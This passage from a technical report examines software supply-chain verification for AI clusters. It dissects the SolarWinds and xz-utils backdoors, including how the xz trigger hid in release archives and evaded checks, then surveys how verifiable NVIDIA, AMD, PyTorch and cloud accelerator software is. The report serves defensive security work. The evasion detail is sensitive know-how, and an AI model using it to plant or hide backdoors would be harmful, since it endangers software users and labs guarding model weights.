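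The evidence for the new system is SolarWinds' own description. The company says it compares the builds itself. It does not mention an outside party that repeats the comparison or say whether the results must match bit for bit. The accounting firm KPMG inspected its build environments closely, but SolarWinds presents that work as part of the investigation into the attack, not as a test of the new system. The signature on an Orion release does not show customers whether the three builds matched.

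SolarWinds could make the comparison easier to verify by having each environment sign the hash of its output and publishing all three signatures with the release. A customer could then check that the hashes agree, but would still have to trust that the environments were separate. Moving one of the three builds to an outside organization would deal with that problem, since an intruder who controlled all of SolarWinds' systems would still have to break into the outside organization's.

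## Would it have exposed the xz-utils backdoor?

An outside rebuilder could have exposed the SolarWinds attack because the source code in the repository was clean. The xz-utils backdoor of 2024 is a harder test because the attacker was one of the project's maintainers, who could change the source code, make the official releases and sign them.

xz-utils is a set of open-source compression tools that many Linux systems include. Debian, Fedora and some other distributions also load its library, liblzma, into sshd, the program that lets administrators log in to a server remotely. sshd doesn't use liblzma itself, but these distributions modify it to work with the startup manager systemd, whose own library needs liblzma. The backdoor let the attacker run any command on such a server without logging in. On a GPU cluster, that could have meant control of machines that hold model weights.

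### How "Jia Tan" became a maintainer

Lasse Collin ran xz-utils as an unpaid hobby. According to Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project a small, harmless patch in October 2021. A second patch a month later fixed an apparent problem with reproducible builds.

Between April and June 2022, posters using two other names, Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens, complained on the project's mailing list about slow progress and urged Collin to hand the project over to someone else. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and that Jia Tan might take on a bigger role. Cox thinks the complaints probably came from fake identities created to put pressure on Collin. By the end of 2022 Jia Tan was adding commits directly to the repository, and made a first release in March 2023.

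The attack itself took about five weeks. On 23 February 2024 Jia Tan added files containing the hidden backdoor to the repository, and the next day published version 5.6.0. Debian added it to its development branch two days later. The backdoor soon caused errors in Valgrind, a tool that finds memory bugs, so Jia Tan replaced the files and published version 5.6.1 on 9 March. The commit message for the replacement files claimed that they would be easier to reproduce.

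Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, found the backdoor while investigating why remote logins on his Debian machines used so much processor time. He reported on 29 March, in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024), that a failed login took 0.8 seconds with the backdoored library, up from 0.3 seconds. By then, few distributions had adopted the backdoored versions, and most of those had done so only in pre-releases.

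### Test files and a build script

Jia Tan split the backdoor in two. Most of the malicious code was in compressed test files in the public repository. Testing compression software requires such files, including deliberately damaged ones. Long before Jia Tan arrived, the project's documentation had explained that developers made many of them by hand and that these had no source more readable than the files themselves.

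The test files did nothing by themselves. The trigger was in a build script that appeared only in the release archive, the package of source code that a maintainer publishes for each version. During a build, the script extracted the malicious code from the test files and added it to liblzma. Someone who read only the repository would have seen unexplained test data and no code that ran it.

Release archives often contain files that aren't in the repository. For example, many C projects use Autotools to generate a script that adapts the build to each computer. Maintainers put the generated script in the archive so that users don't need Autotools. In xz 5.8.1, a later, clean release, this script has 26,434 lines.

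The trigger ran only on Linux for 64-bit PC processors, and only during the build of a Debian or RPM package (Fedora uses RPM). Freund thought the second condition was probably meant to make the problem harder for investigators to reproduce.

### Checks that would have passed

An SBOM for an affected system would have correctly listed xz-utils 5.6.1, its producer and its hash. A reviewer could have caught 3CX's altered libraries by comparing them with the published originals, but the published xz-utils release was itself malicious. Its signature was also valid, and Collin's page about the incident, *xz backdoor* (2024), confirms that Jia Tan created and signed the archives for both malicious versions. SBOMs would have been useful after Freund's report, when organizations needed to find machines with those versions.

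A rebuild would have missed the backdoor. The distribution built its library from the release archive rather than from the repository's source code for the same version. A rebuilder who followed the same instructions would have used the same archive and produced an identical library, with the same backdoor. Debian's 2026 reproducibility rule wouldn't have blocked the package either, because the rebuilders start from Debian's source package, which contained the release archive.

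A rebuilder who didn't carefully match Debian's build setup might have come closer to exposing the backdoor. Compiling the archive without Debian's packaging tools would not have set off the trigger, so the resulting library would have lacked the backdoor and differed from Debian's. But the rebuilder would probably have blamed the mismatch on their different build setup.

### Comparing the archive with the repository

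The difference between *a* and *r* was public from the day of release. A packager who wrote to the Debian mailing list (2024) soon after the disclosure said he typically compared the two before packaging anything, and had assumed that other packagers' tools did the same. He thought an automatic check might have kept the backdoor out of Debian. He argued that developers expect commits to be small and well described, and are used to challenging ones that look wrong, even from a project's main developer.

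Otto Kekäläinen, another Debian developer, disagrees. In *Could the XZ backdoor have been detected with better Git and Debian packaging practices?*, he concludes that a diligent packager using Debian's best tools would not have noticed anything. A new Autotools file in an archive is normal, and such files are full of commands that look suspicious to anyone who doesn't know the system. The one clue he found was the script's version number, which was 30 when copies in other packages had numbers such as 3 or 5. He considers it unreasonable to expect packagers to check such details.

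Kekäläinen's objection is convincing if a person reads through the differences, but weaker if a program checks them. The malicious script was an altered copy of a standard file, so a program could have flagged it by checking its hash against those of the published versions. The program would also have flagged harmless local edits, which somebody would have had to investigate.

Another approach is to compare what the source files produce instead of the files themselves. *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor* (Malka, 2025) proposes building xz once from the archive and once from the repository, then checking whether the results are identical. Extra documentation or generated scripts shouldn't matter if they don't change the result. This works only if the program builds reproducibly, and xz did in all 17 snapshots of the Nix package collection that Malka examined.

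Malka tried the method on the backdoored version. At first, the library built from the archive was identical to the one built from the repository, because the trigger didn't run on NixOS, the Linux distribution based on Nix. He then set a variable that made the build look like an RPM build. This time the archive's library was 258 kilobytes and the repository's was 210, and the larger one contained functions that the other lacked.

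This is good evidence that the comparison works, but only when the build conditions activate the backdoor. Malka acknowledges that an ordinary NixOS build would not have exposed it. To find it, Debian and Fedora would each have had to compare builds made with their own packaging tools. An attacker targeting one frontier lab could write a backdoor that activates only on that lab's build machines, and then only the lab could find it by comparing builds.

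Building everything from the repository would avoid the comparison, but some packages make this difficult. NixOS builds xz very early, before most other software. Building xz from the repository requires Autotools, which itself depends on xz. NixOS avoids this circular dependency by using the release archive. Malka proposes building xz a second time, from the repository, once the other tools are available. He assumes that the first, untrusted copy of xz cannot corrupt the second build.

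### If the trigger had been in the repository

Some Debian developers doubted that using the repository would have prevented the attack. In a message quoted on the Debian mailing list, Vincent Bernat argued that Jia Tan would have put the trigger in the repository too. Someone replied that more developers now build and test from the repository than from archives, so more people might have come across the trigger.

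Readers of the Linux news site LWN had the same argument. In a comment on *A backdoor in xz*, mdeslaur (2024) thought nobody would have noticed the trigger if it had been in the repository, and that the mismatch between the repository and the release archive had made it easy to spot. Another reader answered that Jia Tan could have used the repository and presumably chose the archive because it was less visible. That is a reasonable inference about what Jia Tan believed, but it doesn't show that the archive was actually less visible.

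There is some direct evidence that malicious changes could survive in the repository. In late February 2024, a commit by Jia Tan added a stray full stop to a small program that tested whether the computer supported Landlock, a Linux feature that restricts what a program can do. The full stop prevented the test from compiling, so the build always treated Landlock as unavailable and left the protection out. Git lists Collin as the committer, and Cox thinks Collin probably missed the full stop. Collin later reviewed the project's history and wrote in notes on the Tukaani website that he had found no sign of forged committer names.

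### Provenance for the release archive

Provenance for Debian's finished package would have listed the official archive as an input, with the correct hash. Provenance for the archive could have revealed more. Suppose the project had built its archives on a hosted platform that issued signed provenance. An archive that Jia Tan put together by hand would have had none. If Jia Tan had run the platform on an altered copy of the code, the provenance would have shown that the code did not come from the official repository. SLSA gives a similar example, in which someone fetches the code, changes it locally and then requests a build.

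Jia Tan's remaining option would have been to change the official release process so that it inserted the trigger. The provenance would then have been valid, but the change would have been public if the process was defined in the repository.

These benefits depend on verifiers who had decided what to expect before February 2024 and rejected anything else. For an open-source project, the expectations usually come from the maintainers. Jia Tan was one of the two maintainers and had gained control of the project's web page in January, so Jia Tan could have announced a new way of making releases. For source revisions, SLSA recommends protecting expectations against changes by one person, for example by requiring a second person's approval. Expectations about how xz releases were made would have needed the same protection.

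### Would a second reviewer have stopped Jia Tan?

The Intercept (2024) reported that Jia Tan, as co-maintainer, could add code without anyone's approval. The commit that introduced the malicious test files was not first proposed for others to discuss. SLSA's Source Level 4 would have required a second trusted person, most obviously Collin, to approve it.

It is unclear whether Collin would have refused. Under SLSA, a review system should present changes in a form that is meaningful to the reviewer, for example by displaying an image instead of its raw data, but a deliberately damaged compressed file has no equivalent display. Kekäläinen thinks another xz developer could have noticed that the commit added test data without any test code. But Collin explains in his notes that an existing test picked up new files automatically, so the lack of new test code may not have looked strange.

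A stricter rule, requiring a generator program for every binary test file, might have helped by giving reviewers something they could read and run. Collin writes in his notes that he kept one commit, which does nothing by itself now that the backdoor is gone, in case somebody adds proper files "along with a generator program". Under such a rule, Jia Tan would have had to write an innocent-looking generator that produced the malicious data, which is possible but harder than submitting unexplained data.

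The Source track also depends on the two accounts belonging to different people. The attacker probably controlled several identities already. An account named Hans Jansen had contributed code in 2023 that the backdoor later relied on, and reappeared in March 2024 to ask Debian to adopt version 5.6.1. SLSA makes the producer responsible for ensuring that nobody controls more than one account with review rights. A company can check its employees' identities, but a volunteer who knows contributors only by email has little chance of doing so. An attacker who spent more than two years building one trusted identity could build a second.

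Even a perfect review of the repository would have missed the trigger, because the trigger was never in the repository. To cover it, the project would have needed both mandatory review and releases built only from reviewed code. Jia Tan would then have had to get both halves of the backdoor past another person, which is the best case for SLSA in this attack.

xz-utils also exposes a difficulty with source integrity, which depends on what the producer intended. SLSA's *Source integrity threats*, from an earlier version of the specification, treats agreement between two trusted people as a proxy for that intention. But Jia Tan was half of the producer. Collin plainly didn't intend the backdoor, so it is natural to call it a violation. An outsider looking at the records in March 2024 would have seen a recognized maintainer making an official release.

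### How distributions obtain source code now

Some distributions reacted within days. Arch Linux switched to building xz 5.6.1 from the repository's source on 28 March, a day before the public disclosure, and Haiku, an open-source operating system, moved to repository snapshots on 30 March. Debian returned to an older version of xz and stopped its package builds to reinstall the build machines.

The xz project published a clean release, 5.6.2, on 29 May 2024. Larabel (2024), in *XZ 5.6.2 Released With The Frightening Backdoor Removed*, reported that Sam James had joined Collin as a supporting maintainer. Collin removed some generated documentation from future archives, partly to reduce the number of generated files, but the archives still differ a lot from the repository. Version 5.8.1 includes a file with the same name as the malicious script, although the build has a real use for the new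 file.

Debian has changed less than one might expect. When Kekäläinen audited its xz package in October 2025, he knew of no Debian system that checked whether source packages came from the original projects. He had seen many packages with incorrect download settings, and some whose maintainers had made the "original" archive by hand. About 93% of Debian's source packages had a Git repository on its development server, but Debian didn't require one, and important packages such as Bash had none. A repository could also differ from what the maintainer had uploaded. A newer service, tag2upload, prevents this for the maintainers who use it by making the source package from a signed Git tag.

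Projects can also make their archives easier to check. PostgreSQL, a database system, generates its archives reproducibly, so anyone can recreate one from the repository and compare hashes. *Towards reproducible minimal source code tarballs* proposes leaving generated files out of archives, and describes a trial with a small library called Libntlm. With either method, a difference between an archive and its repository, like the one in xz, would be a warning sign instead of routine. Both methods depend on each project's maintainers, so Malka expects adoption to be slow.

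### Source code that matches and is still malicious

If Jia Tan had put the trigger in the repository, none of the comparisons in this section would have exposed it. The archive would have matched the repository, the two builds would have been identical, and a Level 3 platform could have signed accurate provenance for them. This evidence can show which source code a binary was built from but not whether that code is benign, so somebody still has to read the code or notice that the program behaves strangely, as Freund did.

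Reading the code is slow even under good conditions. After the disclosure, Collin reviewed the project's commits one by one, starting from December 2022. He knew the code better than anyone and already knew which files were malicious. He published the first partial notes on 15 April and version 1.0 on 29 May, two months after Freund's report. Removing the malicious files from the history would have required dropping only eight commits, and most of Jia Tan's other work was sound. A reviewer of a GPU driver would have much more code to read and no list of suspicious files.

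## How much of a GPU cluster's software can be checked today?

What a third party can check about a layer of software depends on whether the source code is public, whether the vendor supplies an SBOM and publishes provenance, and whether anyone outside the vendor has reproduced the build. NVIDIA's driver is the best place to start because most AI clusters depend on it and NVIDIA publishes the source of one important part.

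### NVIDIA's open kernel modules

NVIDIA's Linux driver includes five kernel modules. The main one, nvidia.ko, controls the GPU. The module nvidia-uvm.ko manages memory that the GPU shares with the main processor, and nvidia-peermem.ko lets network cards read and write GPU memory directly. Tampering with any of these three could expose model weights.

For years NVIDIA shipped these modules only in closed form. It released the first open-source version in May 2022 and later announced that open modules would become the default in driver release 560 (Armstrong 2024, *NVIDIA Transitions Fully Towards Open-Source GPU Kernel Modules*). NVIDIA still offers closed modules for its Turing, Ampere, Ada and Hopper GPUs, but Blackwell and later GPUs work only with the open ones. Confidential Computing, which protects data on the GPU from the server's own administrators, also requires the open modules.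 A lab that buys current NVIDIA hardware therefore runs kernel modules whose source anyone can read. According to NVIDIA's *Kernel Modules*, the company publishes that source with every driver release, on GitHub and as an archive on its download server.

NVIDIA's developers don't work in the public repository for its open GPU kernel modules. According to the repository's README, reproduced in SourceForge's *NVIDIA Linux Open GPU Kernel Module*, the open modules share a code base with the closed drivers, and NVIDIA performs "various processing" on the shared code to produce the published source. The public repository mostly receives one large commit per release.

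The public history of NVIDIA's releases gives a reviewer little evidence that the source code is untampered. After the xz-utils attack, the project's maintainer, Lasse Collin, could review each commit and see which account had made it. For an NVIDIA release, the public history shows only that thousands of lines changed between two versions. NVIDIA keeps the records of who wrote and approved each change in its internal systems. If an intruder added malicious code there, NVIDIA could unknowingly publish it in the next snapshot.

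Publishing the source still helps, because an attacker who changes the shared code has to leave the change where outsiders can find it, unless the processing step removes it. A reviewer can also compare the GitHub source with the archive on the download server. The two should contain the same code, since NVIDIA presents both as the source of the same release. The same kind of comparison would have revealed the xz trigger.

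### The pre-built object file

A lab can install the open modules without compiling most of their code. The source consists of a thin layer that connects the module to a particular version of the Linux kernel and a larger part that doesn't depend on the operating system. The thin layer has to match the kernel, so each customer may need to compile it on their own machine. NVIDIA compiles the larger part itself and includes it in its installer as an object file, which is machine code ready to be joined to other code. For nvidia.ko, this file is nv-kernel.o_binary.

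In the 2022 release, the file was 6.3 megabytes in the open version of the module and 44 megabytes in the closed version, according to the independent technical site threedots.ovh. Much of the difference is probably code that the open version leaves to firmware on the GPU.

The pre-compiled modules, which NVIDIA calls a convenience, save time but also allow the kind of attack used against SolarWinds. An intruder on NVIDIA's build platform could add code to the object file without changing the source on GitHub.

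A lab can avoid this by compiling the modules itself. NVIDIA's instructions are to remove any existing driver, run the installer with an option that leaves out the kernel modules, then download and build the published source. The source must be from the same release as the rest of the driver. The lab then relies on its own compiler and build machines for the kernel modules instead of NVIDIA's. A third party would need evidence that the lab did this, such as signed provenance from the lab's build platform.

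### How to rebuild the module and compare it

If the lab uses NVIDIA's object file, a third party could test it as follows:

1. Obtain the driver installer from the lab, hash it, and compare the hash with that of the public download for the same version.
2. Unpack the installer without running it and take out nv-kernel.o_binary. Call this file *o*.
3. Download the published source for the same version from GitHub and from NVIDIA's download server, and check that the two copies agree.
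4. Find out which compiler NVIDIA used. Compilers often write their name and version into the object files they produce, so *o* may contain the answer.
5. Compile the part of the source that doesn't depend on the operating system, with the same compiler and settings. Call the result *o′*.
6. Compare H(*o*) with H(*o′*). If they differ, use diffoscope or a disassembler to find out where.

The comparison uses the object file because two honest customers can end up with different copies of the finished module, nvidia.ko. NVIDIA requires customers to build the connecting layer with the compiler that built their kernel, which can vary. Timestamps can also make kernel builds differ. Linux kernel documentation's *Reproducible builds* lists three places where the kernel embeds them, including its version string. If the lab's build system signs each module with a newly created key, the signatures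 will differ too.

Even the object file probably won't match on the first attempt. An installed NVIDIA driver reports a version line that usually includes the build machine's name and the build time, and the object file seems to contain this text. The reviewer can copy these values from *o* and set them before compiling. Compiler options are harder to recover. NVIDIA accepts any reasonably modern version of GCC or Clang, the two main open-source C compilers, so this requirement doesn't identify the compiler NVIDIA used.

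The processing of the shared code could cause a mismatch that is harder to eliminate. NVIDIA may compile its object file from the internal code rather than the published version. If the processing removes comments, for example, it changes the line numbers in some error messages, so an outsider's object file would differ from NVIDIA's even though the program does the same thing. An outsider could not tell in advance which differences to expect.

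If H(*o*) = H(*o′*), the reviewer has strong evidence that NVIDIA's object file came from the published source. A mismatch would prove much less. The reviewer could compare the two files function by function, which is slow but possible for a 6-megabyte file, and might be left with a few hundred differences that look like harmless effects of the compiler. A skilled attacker would try to make malicious code look like one of these differences.

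Searches turned up no published result of this comparison, from NVIDIA or anyone else, though someone may have done it privately. NVIDIA could make the check much easier by compiling the shipped object from the public source and publishing the exact compiler, options and date. It wouldn't have to disclose any more of its code.

Debian's rebuilders can't verify the NVIDIA kernel module that a machine runs. Debian distributes the open modules in a package that uses DKMS, which compiles them on the user's machine. A rebuilder can confirm what is in the package, but the compiled module has no published hash to check it against. The package is also out of date. In August 2026 Debian's *nvidia-open-gpu-kernel-modules* tracking page listed version 550.163.01 in the development branch, while NVIDIA had reached 610.57.04. Debian removed the package from its testing branch in April.

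### Firmware on the GPU

Much of the open modules' work runs on a processor inside the GPU, the GPU System Processor (GSP). According to NVIDIA's *GSP Firmware*, the GSP can take over tasks that the driver used to perform on the server's main processor, including starting and managing the GPU. NVIDIA ships the GSP's firmware with the driver, and GPUs that support it use it by default.

The GSP firmware is closed source. NVIDIA distributes it as a compiled program without the names that would help an analyst understand it, and Debian classifies it as non-free firmware. Searches found no SBOM or provenance for it, and nobody outside NVIDIA can rebuild it without the source. Even if a reviewer verifies the open kernel module nvidia.ko, the firmware that the module loads onto the GPU to manage the same hardware remains unchecked.

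The GPU does check who signed the firmware. Courbot, an NVIDIA engineer, described the process in a post to a Linux kernel mailing list. The driver first loads Booter, a small signed program with the privileges needed to start code on the GSP. A bootloader then verifies and loads the GSP firmware. An intruder who has only taken over a lab's server should therefore be unable to substitute their own firmware, unless they find a flaw in these steps. But the check would accept a malicious version if NVIDIA's own systems had signed it, as SolarWinds' systems signed a malicious version of Orion.

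A third party can check whether a lab received the same firmware as other people. NVIDIA contributed GSP firmware files to linux-firmware, a public collection that Linux distributions use. Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git* quotes an explanation that the files came from the ordinary driver package. A reviewer could hash the lab's copy and compare it with the copy in linux-firmware, if the collection has that version, or with the one in the public installer. A mismatch would be a serious warning. A match would show that the file on disk wasn't altered for that lab, but it wouldn't rule out a malicious version sent to everyone.

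The GPU and the network card also have firmware stored on the cards themselves. This firmware is closed too, and it is harder for a reviewer to hash than a file on a server's disk. Some GPUs can report signed measurements of their firmware, a form of remote attestation.

### The user-space driver and CUDA

AI programs reach the kernel modules through CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for running general calculations on its GPUs, which includes libraries for operations such as matrix multiplication. These libraries use the user-space driver, the part of the driver that runs as part of an ordinary program. NVIDIA ships the same closed-source user-space driver whether the customer installs open or closed kernel modules.

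Most of the driver may stay closed. In the forum thread *Clarifying 560 series drivers' open sourced'ness vs kernel-module-type=proprietary*, someone who appears to be an NVIDIA employee wrote that they were "not aware of any plans" to publish other parts of the driver's source. They also confirmed that NVIDIA's closed user-space software can't run on nouveau, the independent open-source kernel driver for NVIDIA GPUs. A lab that uses CUDA therefore can't switch to a fully open driver.

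Closed libraries would be an attractive place to hide malicious code. They do arithmetic on the unencrypted weights, and they run inside the lab's own programs with the same access to files and the network. NVIDIA's compiler for GPU code is also closed. It translates even programs that the lab wrote itself, so a malicious copy could alter them in the way Thompson described, and outsiders can't test it with diverse double-compiling.

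A search found no SBOM for NVIDIA's driver or for the CUDA Toolkit, a package of compilers and libraries. The nearest substitute is the *Acknowledgements* chapter of the driver's manual, which contains license notices for third-party code in the driver, such as the compression library lz4. The notices can help someone tell whether a flaw in lz4 might affect the driver, but they aren't meant to be a complete inventory, and they give no hashes that a reviewer could compare with files.

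The most practical check is again to compare the files that different customers receive. NVIDIA's download server has a public index of driver packages, with a machine-readable manifest for each release. Such manifests normally list the hash of each package. A third party could use these hashes to confirm that a lab's files are the ones NVIDIA offers to everybody, but not that NVIDIA's build was free of tampering.

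### NVIDIA's containers, SBOMs and VEX files

NVIDIA distributes much of its application software as containers through the NGC Catalog, its online software library, and supplies much more evidence for these containers than for its driver. It signs every container image it publishes there. For enterprise containers, it also reviews each SBOM before release and lets customers download it as a JSON file.

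According to NVIDIA's *NGC Catalog User Guide*, anyone can download from the public part of the catalog without signing in, but some containers are only for paying subscribers. A third party would need its own subscription or the lab's copies to check those containers.

NVIDIA describes a container signature as showing that the container "has not been tampered with". That is true only from the moment of signing.

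The SBOM's usefulness depends on where each file came from. A container for AI work typically holds operating-system packages, open-source Python packages and NVIDIA's compiled libraries. A reviewer can compare the operating-system and Python packages with public copies, as in the 3CX case, but there is no independently built copy of NVIDIA's libraries. The container may also hold files that aren't listed in any package record, as Reddypalle and colleagues found in public images.

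NVIDIA also publishes VEX files that explain why customers can ignore certain scanner alerts about its enterprise containers. NVIDIA's *Vulnerability Response* lists three situations in which it issues one: NVIDIA or Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, has already fixed the component but scanners still flag it; something else prevents attackers from exploiting the flaw; or the alert is a mistake.

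VEX files could help explain hash mismatches, though they aren't evidence about tampering. If NVIDIA or Canonical has patched an open-source library, its hash won't match the original project's release. A VEX file that mentions the patch gives the reviewer an innocent explanation to check. The reviewer may be able to compare a library patched by Canonical with Ubuntu's package, but one that NVIDIA patched and compiled itself may have no public copy.

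### Provenance for a cluster-management tool

NVIDIA publishes its best evidence for AI Cluster Runtime (AICR), a newer and much smaller product. This open-source tool sets up GPU clusters with tested combinations of drivers, operators and other software. NVIDIA released it as an early (alpha) version with configurations for H100 and Blackwell GPUs.

NVIDIA's *Security* policy for AICR, copied in May 2026, says that the tool's container images have signed SBOMs and SLSA provenance, recorded in Sigstore's public log. Each provenance record identifies the source commit, the build workflow and the run that produced the image. NVIDIA also publishes the build logs. NVIDIA's *Supply Chain Verification* adds that each image comes with a signed archive of source code. Together, these give an outsider nearly everything needed to attempt a rebuild.

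NVIDIA rates this provenance at Build Level 3, which may be too high. Projects on GitHub normally reach Level 3 through a shared workflow, but in NVIDIA's example record, for version 0.8.12, a workflow in the AICR repository itself signed the build, which looks more like Level 2. NVIDIA may have changed the process since, and a reviewer can check the record for the current version.

The more important gap is in the software AICR installs. In the same policy, NVIDIA acknowledges that several of its other images had only ordinary signatures, without SLSA provenance or signed SBOMs. These include the GPU Operator, which can install and update NVIDIA's driver on every server in a Kubernetes cluster, and the Network Operator, which does a similar job for network software. NVIDIA's AICR developers had asked the teams responsible for these images to add the missing provenance and SBOMs. NVSentinel,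 a tool that detects and repairs GPU faults, already had signatures, provenance and signed SBOMs.

A reviewer could verify the tool that sets up the cluster, but would have to trust NVIDIA's assurances about the driver and the program that installs it. An attacker could target one of those less protected parts.

AICR offers a starting point for an inventory. NVIDIA publishes a machine-readable list of every container image the tool can deploy, including those from other organizations, and refreshes it weekly. A third party could compare this list with the lab's inventory and ask about anything in the inventory that isn't on the list.

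But the list doesn't always fix the exact files. AICR sets the version of each Helm chart, a package of instructions for installing software on Kubernetes. It identifies some container images by hash, but for others it uses whichever image the chart specifies, often by a tag such as "v1.2". The publisher can move a tag to a different image, so two clusters set up from the same AICR release could receive different files. NVIDIA plans to address this by checking hashes when the cluster admits an image. Until then, the reviewer should record the hash of each image the lab downloaded.

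A lab can also sign the configuration files that AICR generates. The signature links the files to the person or system that created them and to the copy of AICR used. The files are unsigned by default, but a third party could reasonably ask the lab to turn signing on, because it takes little effort and makes later changes easier to detect.

### AMD's ROCm

AMD, NVIDIA's main competitor in data-center GPUs, publishes far more of its code. Its kernel driver, amdgpu, is part of the Linux kernel. ROCm, its counterpart to CUDA, is almost entirely open source, including the compiler and the libraries for matrix arithmetic.

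AMD's software gives a third party options that it doesn't have with NVIDIA's. Changes to amdgpu go through public mailing lists before they enter the kernel, so a reviewer can see who proposed and who accepted each one. The reviewer can also rebuild the user-space libraries and apply diverse double-compiling to a compiler whose source is available. Debian builds its own packages of many ROCm libraries, and its rebuilders can test whether those packages are reproducible.

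Those advantages may not extend to the files a lab installs. AMD offers its own driver and ROCm packages for data-center customers, and these may differ from the versions in the Linux kernel or in Debian. Rebuilding Debian's package successfully therefore doesn't verify AMD's. The reviewer would have to rebuild AMD's packages from AMD's source, with the compiler and settings AMD used. ROCm's libraries also contain code compiled separately for each generation of GPU, so a full rebuild takes a lot of computing time.

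AMD's GPUs depend on closed firmware too. When NVIDIA added its GSP files to linux-firmware, Phoronix reported that AMD's folder there held about 80 megabytes of firmware for GPUs from the past decade or more, including the Instinct accelerators used for AI. Outsiders can't rebuild the lowest layer of software on either company's GPUs.

### The official PyTorch packages

Many labs write and train models in PyTorch, an open-source framework. Anyone can read its source and follow individual changes on GitHub, including the discussion and approval of most of them. This makes its source history much easier to examine than the NVIDIA driver's.

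The official packages are harder to check than the source. They contain large compiled libraries written in C++ and CUDA, and a rebuilder would need the right versions of several compilers, including NVIDIA's closed-source one. The version of Google's OSS Rebuild that Dietrich and colleagues tested can't provide evidence for these packages, because it doesn't build Python packages with compiled parts.

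Installing PyTorch for an NVIDIA GPU usually also installs closed-source NVIDIA libraries as separate Python packages. A reviewer who verified every line of PyTorch would still have no independent evidence about the NVIDIA code that multiplies matrices. An SBOM could show which files came from the PyTorch project and which came from NVIDIA.

The lab may not use the official PyTorch packages. NVIDIA builds its own version of PyTorch and distributes it in an NGC container, and a frontier lab may well compile a modified version. The third party should first find out which build the lab uses. If the lab compiles PyTorch itself, the relevant provenance record is the lab's, and the vendor's record covers only the inputs to that build.

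### Google's and Amazon's accelerators

Some frontier models run on chips that cloud companies designed. Google's are called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), and Amazon's main training chip is called Trainium. Both companies publish some of the software for these chips.

Google publishes the source code of XLA, a compiler for machine-learning programs, and JAX, a framework that uses it, but distributes libtpu, the library that operates its TPUs, in compiled form. Customers can obtain the source of the kernel driver and some other parts of Neuron, Amazon's software for its Trainium chips, but Amazon has distributed the main compiler and runtime library as binaries. Both stacks are therefore divided like NVIDIA's, with readable code above and below a closed part that processes the weights.

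A lab that buys NVIDIA servers can at least copy the driver and firmware files it installs, but a lab that rents TPUs or Trainium servers may never have those files, because the cloud company handles much of the firmware and management software. A third party would have to ask Google or Amazon for the files, or for evidence about them.

When Google trains its own models on TPUs, it is both the vendor and the lab. It may have excellent internal evidence. SLSA grew out of a Google system that checks how the company's programs were built before letting them run. But outsiders can't check records that only Google can read, and no separate customer can compare the files it received with what Google meant to send.

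### Server firmware and network switches

The BMC can replace a server's firmware remotely, so it deserves at least as much scrutiny as the GPU driver. Many server makers use closed BMC firmware from AMI, an American firmware company, and adapt it to their own machines. The two companies then share responsibility for the firmware, and a third party would need both to cooperate to examine its source code.

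OpenBMC, a Linux Foundation project, is an open-source alternative that several large technology companies use. It uses the Yocto Project's build system for small Linux systems. Yocto's developers test their core packages for reproducibility, and the system can generate an SBOM during a build. This makes an OpenBMC image much more promising for outsiders to rebuild than a closed one.

A server whose specification sheet lists OpenBMC may still run firmware that outsiders can't rebuild, because server makers add code for their own boards and may keep some of it private. A rebuilder would need the exact source revision, the maker's additions and the build configuration, which the reviewer should request for each server model and firmware version. The rebuilder would also have to remove the maker's signature from the shipped image before comparing it with the rebuilt one.

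A cluster's network also runs a lot of software. Cybersecurity Help's *Software catalogue for nVidia* has 120 entries, including firmware for ConnectX network cards and two switch operating systems, Cumulus Linux and Mellanox OS. Each is released separately and would need its own evidence.

Switches from many manufacturers can run SONiC, an open-source operating system, but SONiC usually depends on a closed library from the company that made the switch's main chip. A reviewer can rebuild the rest of the system, but only the chip maker may be able to build this library, which controls how the chip forwards data. Malicious switch software couldn't read properly encrypted traffic, but labs may leave traffic between GPUs unencrypted for speed, and that traffic can include model weights.

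### Fabric managers, cluster managers and schedulers

Large NVIDIA systems connect GPUs through NVLink, a fast link that lets them work on one model together. NVIDIA's Fabric Manager sets up these connections, and a program called IMEX lets GPUs in different servers share memory. NVIDIA offers both in the same public index as its driver packages. Both are closed source, so a reviewer can compare a lab's copies with the public ones but can't rebuild them from source code.

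A cluster manager installs and updates the software on all the servers. NVIDIA's, Base Command Manager, is also closed source. An attacker who controlled a cluster manager could install an altered driver on every server without having to tamper with the driver at NVIDIA.

Schedulers, which decide which servers run each job, are usually open source. Slurm, the most common scheduler on scientific supercomputers and a popular one for AI training, has public source code. NVIDIA bought its main developer, SchedMD, in December 2025. Many sites compile Slurm themselves from a release archive. They could compare a build from the archive with one from the repository, as Malka proposed for xz-utils.

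NVIDIA announced in 2026 that its KAI Scheduler, one of several schedulers available to labs that use Kubernetes, had joined the Cloud Native Computing Foundation's program for early-stage open-source projects. The company also donated its driver for assigning GPUs to Kubernetes jobs to the Kubernetes community. Moving development to a public project could give outsiders a better record of who changes the code, but it doesn't by itself provide evidence about the finished images. The GPU-assignment driver's image was among those that lacked SLSA provenance in May 2026.

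A lab can also write its own scheduler or heavily modify an existing one. The vendor's evidence does not cover that software at all, but the scheduler has the same control over what runs on each server.

### The evidence by layer

In the table, "none found" means searches of public material found no evidence, though some may exist. "Not assessed" means the question is open. "Rebuilt by outsiders" refers to a published comparison of an outsider's build with the vendor's own file.

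| Layer | Source code | SBOM | Provenance | Rebuilt by outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debian operating system | Public | Not assessed | Build records for rebuilders | Most packages |
| NVIDIA open kernel modules | Public, as release snapshots | None found | None found | None found |
| NVIDIA GSP firmware | Closed | None found | None found | Impossible without source |
| NVIDIA user-space driver and CUDA libraries | Closed | None found, only license notices | None found | Impossible without source |
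| NVIDIA enterprise containers on NGC | Partly public | Yes, with VEX files | None found, only signatures | None found |
| AICR images | Public | Yes, signed | Yes, signed and logged | Not assessed |
| NVIDIA GPU Operator and Network Operator images | Public | No signed SBOM in May 2026 | None in May 2026 | Not assessed |
| AMD driver and ROCm | Almost all public | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed |
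| AMD GPU firmware | Mostly closed | Not assessed | Not assessed | Impossible for closed parts |
| Official PyTorch packages | Public, except NVIDIA's libraries | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed |
| Google TPU software | Partly public | Not assessed | Not assessed | Impossible for closed parts |
| Amazon Neuron | Partly public | Not assessed | Not assessed | Impossible for closed parts |
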